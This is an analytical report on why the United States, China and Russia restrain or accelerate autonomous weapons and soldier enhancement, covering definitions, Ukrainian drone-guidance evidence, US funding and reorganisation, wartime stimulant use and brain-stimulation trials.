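# Great-power competition over autonomous weapons and human enhancement: why states hold back or push ahead

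## Autonomous weapons, human enhancement and the choice states face

The United States, China and Russia must each decide whether to limit or pursue two military technologies, autonomous weapons and human enhancement. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Human enhancement uses drugs, implants, stimulation or genetic changes to raise a healthy person's abilities above their normal level. A state can restrain (limit a capability) or accelerate (develop and field it as fast as possible). It has to choose without knowing what its rivals will do, and it may not learn for years what they did, because armies keep much of this work secret.

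The value of a state's choice depends on what its rival chooses. If both sides leave the decision to attack with people, neither gives up an advantage, but if only one does, its forces may have to fight an enemy that reacts faster. American officials already reason this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reports that some senior defence leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 also says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Both statements are conditional and neither is a decision to build such weapons, but a planner in Beijing or Moscow could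 still read them as a reason to hurry.

A state can hold back in some ways while pushing ahead in others. It can fund research into a weapon but decline to field it, or let machines shoot at incoming missiles but forbid them to shoot at people. Most decisions are partial in this way, so whether a state counts as holding back or pushing ahead depends a good deal on how those terms are defined.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

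The best-known definition comes from the US Department of Defense. Its directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. A person still switches the weapon on and decides where to send it and what kinds of target it may strike, but the weapon selects the specific target, such as one radar rather than another.

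As the Congressional Research Service points out, the American categories of weapon autonomy are based on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. A fairly crude weapon that matches radar signals against a stored list can therefore be autonomous, while an advanced AI program that recommends targets to an officer is not, provided that the officer really does choose. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so software cannot fill that role. The directive does not cover mines, although they also kill without a human decision at the time.

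Military writers usually sort weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The usual example is a fire-and-forget missile, which steers itself to a tank or aircraft after the operator picks out the target and launches. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous.

With a human on the loop, the machine begins the attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on American warships works this way in automatic mode. Its radar detects an incoming missile, its computer assesses the threat, and the gun fires unless a sailor intervenes. It also has a manual mode in which a sailor must order it to fire, so the label depends as much on how the crew uses the weapon as on the weapon itself.

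When a human is out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or stands by to stop it. A long-standing example is Harpy, a flying munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) explains how it works. A crew can launch Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, Harpy breaks off the attack. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are military targets and how close a match must be, but they never see the particular radar that Harpy attacks.

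The line between the missile and Harpy is less sharp than these examples suggest. Under the American directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but all tanks of a given model do not. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the commander has still selected the targets if the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby. Tan urged the Pentagon to clarify this in the update that the White House had ordered in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

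There is also some confusion about how to classify supervised weapons such as Phalanx. The directive counts them as autonomous because they can select and attack targets without further input, even though someone may interrupt. The Congressional Research Service reserves the term "lethal autonomous weapons" for systems with the human out of the loop, which excludes supervised ones. Under the directive's definition the US Navy has had autonomous weapons for decades, yet the Service wrote in January 2025 that the United States was not known to have any lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. The directive's wider definition is better for thinking about restraint, since a supervisor with a few seconds to react may be able to stop very little.

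Governments have looked for a common definition of autonomous weapons in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the treaty's group of government experts (the CCW GGE on LAWS), covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It still covers a weapon if a human set the parameters of its targets, or if an army could use it just to damage objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) has called the version of this definition in the experts' later draft report "workable and principled" and asked governments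 not to narrow it.

The experts dropped the extra verb, "identify", in May 2025 and restored it that December. For the Pentagon, selecting a target already includes identifying it. If identification is a separate task and the rules apply only when a machine performs all three tasks, a government could give a human a token part in identifying targets and then claim that the rules don't cover its weapon. Joining the verbs with "or" would close that gap, but it could also cover weapons for which a person had chosen every target. In the Lieber Institute piece, Sari proposes returning to "select and engage" and reading selection broadly. That seems right, since choosing the particular thing to attack is what separates Harpy from a guided missile.

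China's proposal is far narrower. In a 2018 paper for the same experts, its government listed five features of the weapons it had in mind, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, that it would kill indiscriminately, and that it could learn and extend its own abilities beyond what humans expected. Harpy would not fit this description, and neither would most weapons an army would want to buy, so a state that agreed to ban only weapons that fit it would give up almost nothing.

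### What counts as human enhancement

Enhancement means raising some ability of a healthy person above that person's normal level. The requirement that the person be healthy separates enhancement from medical treatment, which restores or protects what illness or injury has taken or threatens to take. Fitting a wounded soldier with an artificial hand is treatment, while implanting a device in a healthy soldier's brain so that the soldier can steer a drone faster is enhancement, even if the electronics are much the same.

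Assistance means removable equipment, such as a headset or an exoskeleton (a powered frame worn over the limbs), that helps a soldier without changing body or brain. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, drew a similar line at an event that Brookings describes in *Technology and the "Third Offset" foster innovation*. He put exoskeletons and wearable devices under "assisted" operations and genetic modification of soldiers under "enhanced" ones, adding that the United States was not pursuing the latter but that competitors might. Drugs and implants fall between his examples, but they belong with enhancement because they act on the person. A soldier can take off an exoskeleton after a patrol, whereas a drug has to wear off, an implant may need surgery to remove, and a genetic change may be permanent.

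The second condition, the normal level, is harder to apply. Suppose that an air force gives modafinil, which doctors prescribe to treat narcolepsy, to a healthy pilot who has been awake for thirty hours. One could argue that this is not enhancement, because the drug only brings her back towards her own rested performance. On the other hand, the drug does lift her above the normal level for someone who has been awake that long.

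For military purposes, the drugged pilot should be compared with the same tired pilot without the pill. Tiredness after a long flight is not an illness, and its usual remedy is sleep. The air force gives her the pill so that she can go without sleep, and hopes she can then safely fly for longer. The pill is therefore an enhancement, though a mild and temporary one. Using the rested pilot as the baseline instead would not be a factual mistake, so two governments could agree on everything the drug does and still disagree about whether a ban on enhancement would cover it.

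### Arms races, arms control and the security dilemma

A great power is a state strong enough to affect events far outside its own region, so other states have to plan around it. The United States and China clearly qualify, and Russia does at least on military grounds. Work said at Brookings that American planners had worried less about equally strong opponents after the Cold War, but that China's rise and Russia's recovery had changed this.

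In an arms race, two or more states each acquire weapons faster, or better ones, because the others are doing so. Rising military budgets on both sides are not enough to show a race, since two neighbours might both be replacing old equipment or preparing for different enemies. States in a race would each slow down if they were confident that the others would too. A race can be over numbers, as with battleships before the First World War, or over quality, which is more likely when states are competing in software or medicine.

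Arms control is any mutual limit on developing, holding or using a weapon. It does not include unilateral restraint, in which a state gives up a weapon regardless of what its rival does. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes several kinds of agreement. Some aim to stop the underlying technology from spreading, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty tries to do. Others ban a weapon outright, cap how many each side may own in peacetime, or restrict only its use in war. The limit may be a binding treaty, a political promise or a tacit understanding.

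One reason states make such agreements is to avoid an arms race. According to CNAS, this was a primary motive for the states that signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, since they feared the expense of competing in warships. Most military competition nevertheless goes on without agreements, and the study gives two reasons. Limits require some trust, which is scarcest between the bitter rivals that most need limits. The openness that would reassure a rival might also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit.

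An arms race can start even when no state wants a war. In a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950, one state's defensive preparations make its rival less secure, so the rival arms in turn. Suppose one navy installs guns that shoot down missiles automatically, meaning only to protect its ships. Its rival had been relying on missiles to keep those ships away from its coast, and the missiles are now less useful. The rival may also suspect that the engineers who wrote the defensive software could write an offensive version. It buys more missiles or builds its own autonomous weapons, and the first navy takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Stimulants can have the same effect on a smaller scale, because they can keep a crew awake whether it is guarding a border or crossing it.

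The dilemma does not explain every arms race. Sometimes a state arms because it intends to attack, and its rival is right to fear it. But to the rival, that state can look the same as one arming only to defend itself.

### Why the two technologies belong together

Both technologies address the limits of the human body and mind in war. People take a fraction of a second to react and much longer to weigh a decision. They need sleep, and their judgement gets worse when they are frightened or exhausted. An autonomous weapon replaces the person who would choose and attack a target, while enhancement changes that person but keeps them in the role. American planning has similarly covered both machines and soldiers. The five priorities that Work listed at Brookings included better autonomous weapons as well as exoskeletons and wearables, although the last two assist soldiers rather than enhance them.

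Autonomous weapons and human enhancement offer different advantages. Replacing the person can bring very large gains in speed, because a computer can match a signal to a stored pattern far faster than a trained operator can. No known drug speeds up human reactions to a comparable degree, and stimulants mainly improve endurance. Judgement is harder to improve with either approach. Staying awake does not by itself give a pilot good judgement, and a machine that classifies a vehicle correctly may still be unable to work out why the vehicle is there.

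Autonomous weapons and human enhancement also differ greatly in maturity. Harpy is in service, and so is Rafael's SPICE-250, a more elaborate weapon described in the Lieber Institute piece. SPICE-250 learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and matches them against images from its own camera. Air forces have used stimulants since the Second World War, but implants and genetic changes meant to improve healthy soldiers remain matters of research or speculation, and no state is known to have fielded them. A government worried about a rival's autonomous weapons can therefore study existing machines, but it has much less to go on if it worries about genetically altered soldiers. As Brookings reports it, Work's remark about what competitors might try came without evidence that any of them had done so.

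## What a state gains and risks by removing humans from weapon decisions

Most of the battlefield evidence on autonomy comes from Ukraine, and nearly all of it concerns partial autonomy. Typically, a pilot flies a small first-person-view (FPV) drone using video from its camera and marks a target, such as a truck or a trench, on the screen. Software then steers the drone into the target, a technique called terminal guidance. This does not make the drone an autonomous weapon, because a person still chose the target. States therefore have to estimate what they would gain by letting software choose targets largely from what terminal guidance has achieved.

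The fullest account is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar wrote in March 2025 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. These people know the weapons well, but the manufacturers also profit from selling them.

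### Faster reactions and resistance to jamming

CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds in the signal between drone and pilot. A truck travelling at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot steers towards a place the truck has already left. Guiding the drone with an onboard computer avoids the radio delay. VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian guidance systems, can follow vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h.

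The best test of this took place in September 2026, when Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a defence-technology cluster, tried out drones from seven companies. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and strike it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts. This standard is low, since a drone that hits half the time would pass half the time. But if all seven had been that poor, the chance of six or more passing would have been only one in sixteen. The ministry gave no results for piloted drones on the same course, so the test can't show how much the faster reactions contributed.

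Speed probably matters most against other machines. Russia's newer Shahed-type attack drones are faster and have begun to dodge, and software could follow them better than a pilot watching a delayed video feed. Yet most Ukrainian interceptor drones still lacked AI guidance when Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, spoke to the Kyiv Independent for *AI drones in Ukraine*.

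Resistance to jamming is the better-documented gain. An army jams a drone by broadcasting strong radio noise on the drone's frequencies, which drowns out the pilot's commands. Russian units place portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so a piloted drone tends to lose its link just before it hits. In combat, recognition software can lock on from about a kilometre away on average, before the drone enters the jammed zone, and the drone can then cross the zone without commands from its pilot. It also copes better with Ukraine's own jammers, which often cut off Ukrainian drones by mistake.

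CSIS puts the share of drone strikes that succeed at around 10 to 20 percent without such guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but the figures are estimates from experience, not a count of comparable missions. Units may, for instance, have saved their scarce guided drones for targets they had scouted well. The gain also depends on the pilot. Bondar's interviewees said missions with cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Guidance would roughly double a skilled pilot's success rate, a much smaller gain than the headline figures suggest. A strike also counts as successful if the drone hits within a "reasonable radius", so it may damage a tank without destroying it.

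Manufacturers quote similar numbers. Azhnyuk said that hit rates in one brigade using his products rose from 20 to 80 percent, but called the results preliminary. The president of the American company Shield AI claims 75 percent or more for munitions that use its software, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. Both men are selling the product, and Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in drones. Guidance still plausibly helps a good deal, because a drone that needs no radio link in its last seconds avoids the most common way of stopping it, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

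### More drones per operator, lower costs and fewer casualties

An FPV pilot must concentrate on one drone at a time. If software flies the final approach, the pilot can turn to the next drone a little sooner, and if it flies the whole mission, one person could launch many drones. This matters to Ukraine because Russia has roughly three times the manpower. Software guidance also lets more soldiers operate drones, since they can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

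There is no good wartime figure for how many drones one person can manage. Azhnyuk hopes full autonomy would multiply Ukraine's FPV force "by a factor of 100", but he says mass deployment is still far off. CSIS found only small experiments with swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another. The Pentagon has programmes to let one operator direct several systems, but Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* describes large-scale autonomous coordination as an unsolved problem, particularly where an enemy can disrupt communications.

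In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Bondar estimated that the army wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. In September 2026 the defence ministry said that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, but it gave no starting number, so the total may still be small. More than 200 Ukrainian companies now make AI drones, by the ministry's count in LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

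Guidance saves money because fewer drones miss. CSIS reports that one or two guided drones can often do the work of eight or nine unguided ones, but this follows from the hit rates and is not independent evidence. The average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate, or about 7 at the unguided rate of 15 percent and 1.3 at the guided rate of 75 percent. The Fourth Law's guidance module costs $50 to $100. If the drone itself costs $500, a hit costs about $3,300 without guidance and about $770 with it. If guidance raised the hit rate only to 40 percent, a hit would cost about $1,440, so guidance would still save money even if the modules' sellers had considerably exaggerated the hit rate.

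The effect on casualties is harder to credit to autonomy, because a robot spares the soldier who would otherwise have gone forward, whether or not anyone is steering it. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without any infantry or Ukrainian casualties. Ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Both claims come from a government at war. Soldiers steered the machines by remote control in a similar attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Autonomy might make the operators somewhat safer, because a crew that needs fewer attempts gives the enemy less time to find it, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

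### What the state that fields them may lose

The most obvious danger is that the weapon attacks the wrong target. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a person but could not reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. This is partly because Ukraine's huge store of training footage comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras. With terminal guidance, the pilot makes these distinctions before marking the target. If software has to make them, a low error rate may not be enough. On a road with 10 military trucks and 190 civilian ones, software that classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly would flag about nine or ten military trucks and the same number of civilian ones, so half of its attacks would be on civilian trucks.

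Software also fails when conditions change. In one Ukrainian trial, light rain blurred an attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. Shadows and trees can hide targets from simpler systems, and Russian troops use decoys and camouflage, so engineers have to keep retraining the software on new footage. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the same need to adapt the software to new or complex surroundings. This may be a bigger problem for great powers than for Ukraine. Ukrainian engineers get new pictures of Russian equipment every day, but the United States and China are not at war with each other, so each would enter a first battle with software untested against the other's forces.

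A commander also gives up some control, because the drone is most useful when its radio link is broken and nobody can call it back. If the soldiers it is approaching surrender, or a bus pulls up beside the truck it is targeting, the commander may be unable to stop the attack. VGI-9 lets the pilot make small corrections during the final dive, but only while the link lasts. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could leave a drone threatening friendly forces or civilians. Between two great powers, such a mistake might also start or widen a fight.

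The enemy can also capture drones that miss or crash, and CSIS reports that either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to slow this down, and VGI-9 will not aim without a PIN code. But encryption protects only the program it is applied to, and many Ukrainian developers build on free image-recognition software that Russian engineers can also download. A state that pushes ahead may therefore get a shorter lead than it expected.

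The legal risks are harder to estimate. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier or a program picked the target. After a bad strike, investigators would ask what the commander understood about the weapon's likely errors, which may be hard to establish if even the engineers can't explain the software's choice. Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy or autonomous weapons, which lets its companies move quickly but leaves commanders without a national standard they could later show they had met.

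These losses are mostly modest while a pilot marks the target and software flies the last kilometre. They grow when software searches a wide area for something to attack, because the drone is then more likely to come across civilians and less likely to have a working link. Resistance to jamming does not grow in the same way, because software that flies only the last kilometre already provides much of it. Further gains from full autonomy would come mainly from longer range and larger numbers of drones.

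### Whether fully autonomous attacks have already happened

CSIS found no full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield in March 2025, but by May 2026 this was less clear. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites experts who told the BBC that Ukraine's Hornet drones can find and track targets by themselves after a crew launches them towards an area. Nick Brown, of the defence intelligence company Janes, said Ukraine could send hundreds of them towards a general area more than 100 miles away and rely on AI to direct them to Russian military targets. If nobody approves each attack, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon in the same sense as Harpy, except that it looks for vehicles instead of radars.

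Ukrainian officials describe their policy differently. When the defence ministry announced its September test, it said that a human makes the decision to use a weapon. This could also be true of a Hornet, if launching it counts as the decision. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Ukrainian engineers often use "full autonomy" to mean that a drone does everything from take-off to landing, which is more than the American definition of an autonomous weapon requires. A Hornet could therefore meet the American definition but not the engineers'.

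The evidence is weakest for autonomous attacks on individual people. The reported Hornet strikes targeted supply vehicles and supply routes. There are people in the trucks, but the software is designed to detect the vehicles. Another Ukrainian system, ZIR, can recognise infantry, and its makers are working towards a drone that finds and attacks targets independently. This shows an intention and some of the necessary technology, but not that either army has let software find and attack soldiers without a person approving the attack.

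### What the great powers are building and buying

The United States has published by far the most about its plans. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Trump administration requested roughly $55 billion for programmes tied to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that had received about $225 million the year before. The money would pay for purchases, research, training and upkeep across the armed services. *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the combined request for drones and defences against them was more than $74 billion, three times the 2026 level.

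Congress looks unlikely to provide anything close to this. The administration wanted $53.6 billion for drone production to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority (MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). By December that plan appeared to have failed. The House committee's regular spending bill contains $1 billion for the group (MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*). The Senate version has $6.2 billion for drones and drone defences, including an additional $3 billion for the group (the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*). Even the House figure is more than four times what the group had a year earlier, so funding is rising sharply, but a rival that took the $55 billion at face value would badly overestimate the increase. All of these sums cover drones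 that people fly by remote control as well as autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon is also reorganising. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of autonomous and robotic systems in all the services (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for naming a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

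The command does not exist yet, and its powers are unsettled. The president can create it under existing law, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. But the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and Congress may have to pass a law before it can have its own budget and buy its own equipment. A Senate committee has proposed a similar robotics command with weaker buying powers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support in the House looked doubtful. The army has already ordered its own command for autonomous systems and wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028.

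Neither China nor Russia publishes comparable figures for autonomous weapons, so outsiders have to judge them by equipment and trade. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) notes that Russia's Lancet, a flying munition used in Ukraine, carries a small Nvidia computer that recognises targets in the last phase of flight. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory zone that builds Shahed-type drones. Russia also wants to depend less on other countries, and *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) examines its attempt to build its own industry. It is still far from that goal, since China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones.

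China gains influence over both armies in Ukraine through this trade and its ban on selling key drone parts to Kyiv. The trade is better evidence of China's capacity to manufacture drones than of how much autonomy the Chinese military intends to give them. American planners therefore have little evidence of whether China is holding back on autonomous weapons, while Chinese planners can follow the American debate in public, including proposals that may never be funded.

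### How smaller wars create demand

Great powers learn what works partly by watching wars that are not fought between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues call these wars "non-great-power conflict", which includes civil wars, proxy wars and a great power's war against a weaker state, such as Russia's in Ukraine. They consider it close to certain that fighting in such wars speeds up the development and spread of military AI, but they regard it as an open question whether this faster spread makes war between great powers more likely.

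Engineers in a war can test a guidance system against real jamming and, if it fails, send out a new version within months. The results reach other armies through alliances and trade. Iran, for example, applied lessons from the use of its Shahed drones in Ukraine to weapons it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Governments that see a weapon succeed face pressure to buy something similar, or at least a defence against it.

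American officials openly cite these wars. Hegseth used Ukraine to justify the new command, although he drew a lesson about adapting quickly rather than about any one type of drone. Waves of cheap Iranian drones in the Middle East have also forced the United States and its allies to fire far more expensive interceptors. The Senate committee complains that American forces have been slow to apply the lessons of modern battlefields (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*). Still, an official who already wanted more drones would find Ukraine a convenient argument. The autonomous warfare group replaced an earlier drone programme, Replicator, so at least some of the demand already existed. Kempkey and colleagues accept that much of the current investment may have little to do with any particular war.

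They also point out that the war in Ukraine may show an advantage for defenders. Cheap drones and constant surveillance have inflicted very heavy losses on massed armoured attacks, and if that holds elsewhere, states might feel safer. But if leaders conclude that large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons win wars, each state will want to produce more of them than its rivals.

Governments watching another country's war also probably see the technology at its best, because manufacturers advertise their successes and armies have good reason to hide their failures. The war in Ukraine has shown most clearly that software can finish an attack on a target a person has chosen. It has provided much less evidence about whether software can be trusted to choose targets, particularly in a war over Taiwan or the open Pacific, where the distances, equipment and civilian traffic would be different.

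## What a state gains and risks by enhancing its soldiers

A state that leaves the choice of targets to people might want to enhance those people, but most soldier technology in service is much simpler. War on the Rocks' *Tracing the Future Soldier's Tech Stack* (2026) surveyed US Army programmes and the projects of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, and called existing capabilities "relatively modest". Its examples were night-vision goggles and wearable health sensors, which assist soldiers, and freeze-dried plasma, which treats them. But armies do already use one enhancement, the stimulant pill.

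### Stimulants and wakefulness drugs

Caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up while a person is awake and causes sleepiness. Scientists are less sure how modafinil works, but it seems to alter the levels of several chemicals that carry signals between brain cells, including dopamine. Caffeine peaks in the blood within two hours and falls to half that level four to six hours later. Modafinil takes two to four hours to peak and another 12 to 15 to fall by half, so it suits a long night flight better but may make sleeping afterwards harder.

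How much these drugs help seems to depend on whether the person has slept. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies of rested people who took modafinil, d-amphetamine or methylphenidate (Ritalin). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, pooled seven trials of caffeine in sleep-deprived military personnel. Both report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The last column below converts each effect into the percentage of people on a placebo whom the average person on the drug would outscore if scores follow a bell curve, with 50 percent meaning no effect.

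| Drug and condition | What the tests measured | Effect | Placebo takers outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, rested | All mental tests | 0.12 | 55% |
| Methylphenidate, rested | All mental tests | 0.21 | 58% |
| d-Amphetamine, rested | All mental tests | None found | n/a |
| Caffeine, short of sleep | Vigilance and reactions | 0.73 | 77% |
| Caffeine, short of sleep | Complex thinking | 0.54 | 71% |
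| Caffeine, short of sleep | Military tasks | 0.45 | 67% |

The rested and the tired people took different drugs, so the gap in the table may not be due to tiredness alone. The caffeine figures also come from fewer than 200 people. Two of the seven trials list the same number of men, average age and dosing times, so they may describe a single experiment. On military tasks, caffeine mainly improved speed. In one trial, it restored tired Canadian soldiers' speed at hitting targets but not their precision.

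Modafinil helps tired people too. *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues, 2022) tested 32 Dutch air force staff, 21 of them pilots, on three separate nights. They took modafinil, caffeine or a placebo around midnight, when they had typically been awake for 17 hours. Both drugs reduced the effects of tiredness on every main measure except how accurately people steered a moving dot with a joystick. Eight hours after the dose, people on modafinil reacted faster and felt less sleepy than those on caffeine. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, a study of 11 military student pilots, found that some people may reliably benefit more than others. An air force could therefore test its crews before relying on the drug.

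None of the Dutch volunteers had an adverse reaction, but they took only single doses. Caffeine is generally safe up to about 400 milligrams, and many American service members regularly take more, which can cause tremors and insomnia. The air forces of the United States, France, India and Singapore have approved modafinil against fatigue. They mostly gain extra working hours, because a crew can work through a night when nobody is available to replace it. A crew that has slept gets very little from the drug.

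### Amphetamine in the Second World War

Armies have issued much stronger stimulants than these on a large scale. Troops first took them in combat in the Spanish Civil War, according to *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use*. In the Second World War, Germany and Japan gave their forces methamphetamine, while Britain and the United States gave theirs amphetamine under the brand name Benzedrine.

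The German military tested Pervitin, a brand of methamphetamine, on cadets in 1939 and stopped the first trials early because the cadets complained of heart palpitations. Many of the people it tested never learned what they were taking, according to Psychiatric Times' *What do we know about the health and drug consumption habits*. Officers in the field still sent back enthusiastic reports. Between April and July 1940, as German forces overran western Europe, the manufacturer supplied the army and air force with 35 million tablets. Each tablet contained 3 milligrams and the recommended maximum was 3 to 6 milligrams a day, so this was enough to keep a million men on the full dose for two and a half to five weeks.

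Germany then tightened its controls. In 1941 the government brought Pervitin under its opium law, and the military stopped mass distribution that April after several deaths, according to Facts and Details' *History of Amphetamines and Methamphetamines*. Production was about 9 million tablets a year in 1942 and 1943, according to the same website, which is not a strong source. If that figure is roughly right, the limits greatly reduced the supply but did not end it.

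Britain moved in the opposite direction. The Royal Air Force prohibited Benzedrine in September 1939 but approved it for operations in November 1942. *The Royal Air Force, Bomber Command and the use of Benzedrine Sulphate* (Pugh, 2016) attributes the change to a long process of laboratory tests, operational trials and debate among doctors and officers. *Medical science and the military* (2011) argues instead that the tests never provided solid grounds for approval and came too late to matter, and that British and American officers adopted amphetamine because it made men more confident and aggressive. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a service can run careful tests and still decide on other grounds. *Chemical 24/7* puts the British supply at 73 million tablets.

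Some of the costs came after World War II. Many Japanese soldiers and factory workers had become addicted to methamphetamine, and the army's surplus stocks ended up on the civilian market, where they contributed to the country's first drug epidemic (South China Morning Post's *How World War II got Japan and the US hooked on amphetamines*). Japan's health ministry prohibited its production in 1948.

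Germany limited Pervitin during the war without any promise from its enemies to do the same. The drug was harming German troops, which was a reason to limit it whatever the other side did. The British ban lasted only three years once the fighting had started, which shows how easily such restraint can end. Both governments could at least change their policies quickly, because an army can stop handing out pills.

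### Electrical stimulation of the brain

Transcranial direct current stimulation sends a current of 1 or 2 milliamps through electrodes on the scalp, usually for 20 to 30 minutes. The current slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of brain cells, which should make the cells more or less likely to fire. A related method stimulates the vagus nerve through the skin of the neck or ear. To see whether the current itself helps, researchers give some volunteers a sham treatment, in which the device typically switches off after 30 seconds. These volunteers feel the same tingling at the start, so they shouldn't be able to tell the difference.

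In an experiment at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, volunteers had to manage four tasks at once on a computer screen. The ten who received stimulation did about 30 percent better than those who did not, according to *Current Status, Challenges, and Possible Solutions of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface*.

Later work has been much less encouraging. *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance* (van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 experiments on military personnel or military tasks. In five of them, stimulation had no effect on performance or the researchers did not report performance. Four had mixed results. Only two were clearly positive, and both were small. One compared two groups of eight people, and the other tested 12 Iranian aviators and had a high risk of bias. Two trials with more than 70 people each found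 no benefit. If stimulation worked reliably, the larger trials should have shown it, so chance probably accounts for some of the early successes. *Military applications of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) for enhanced multitasking performance* (Nadler, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) still considers the method promising for multitasking, though it also found that results varied.

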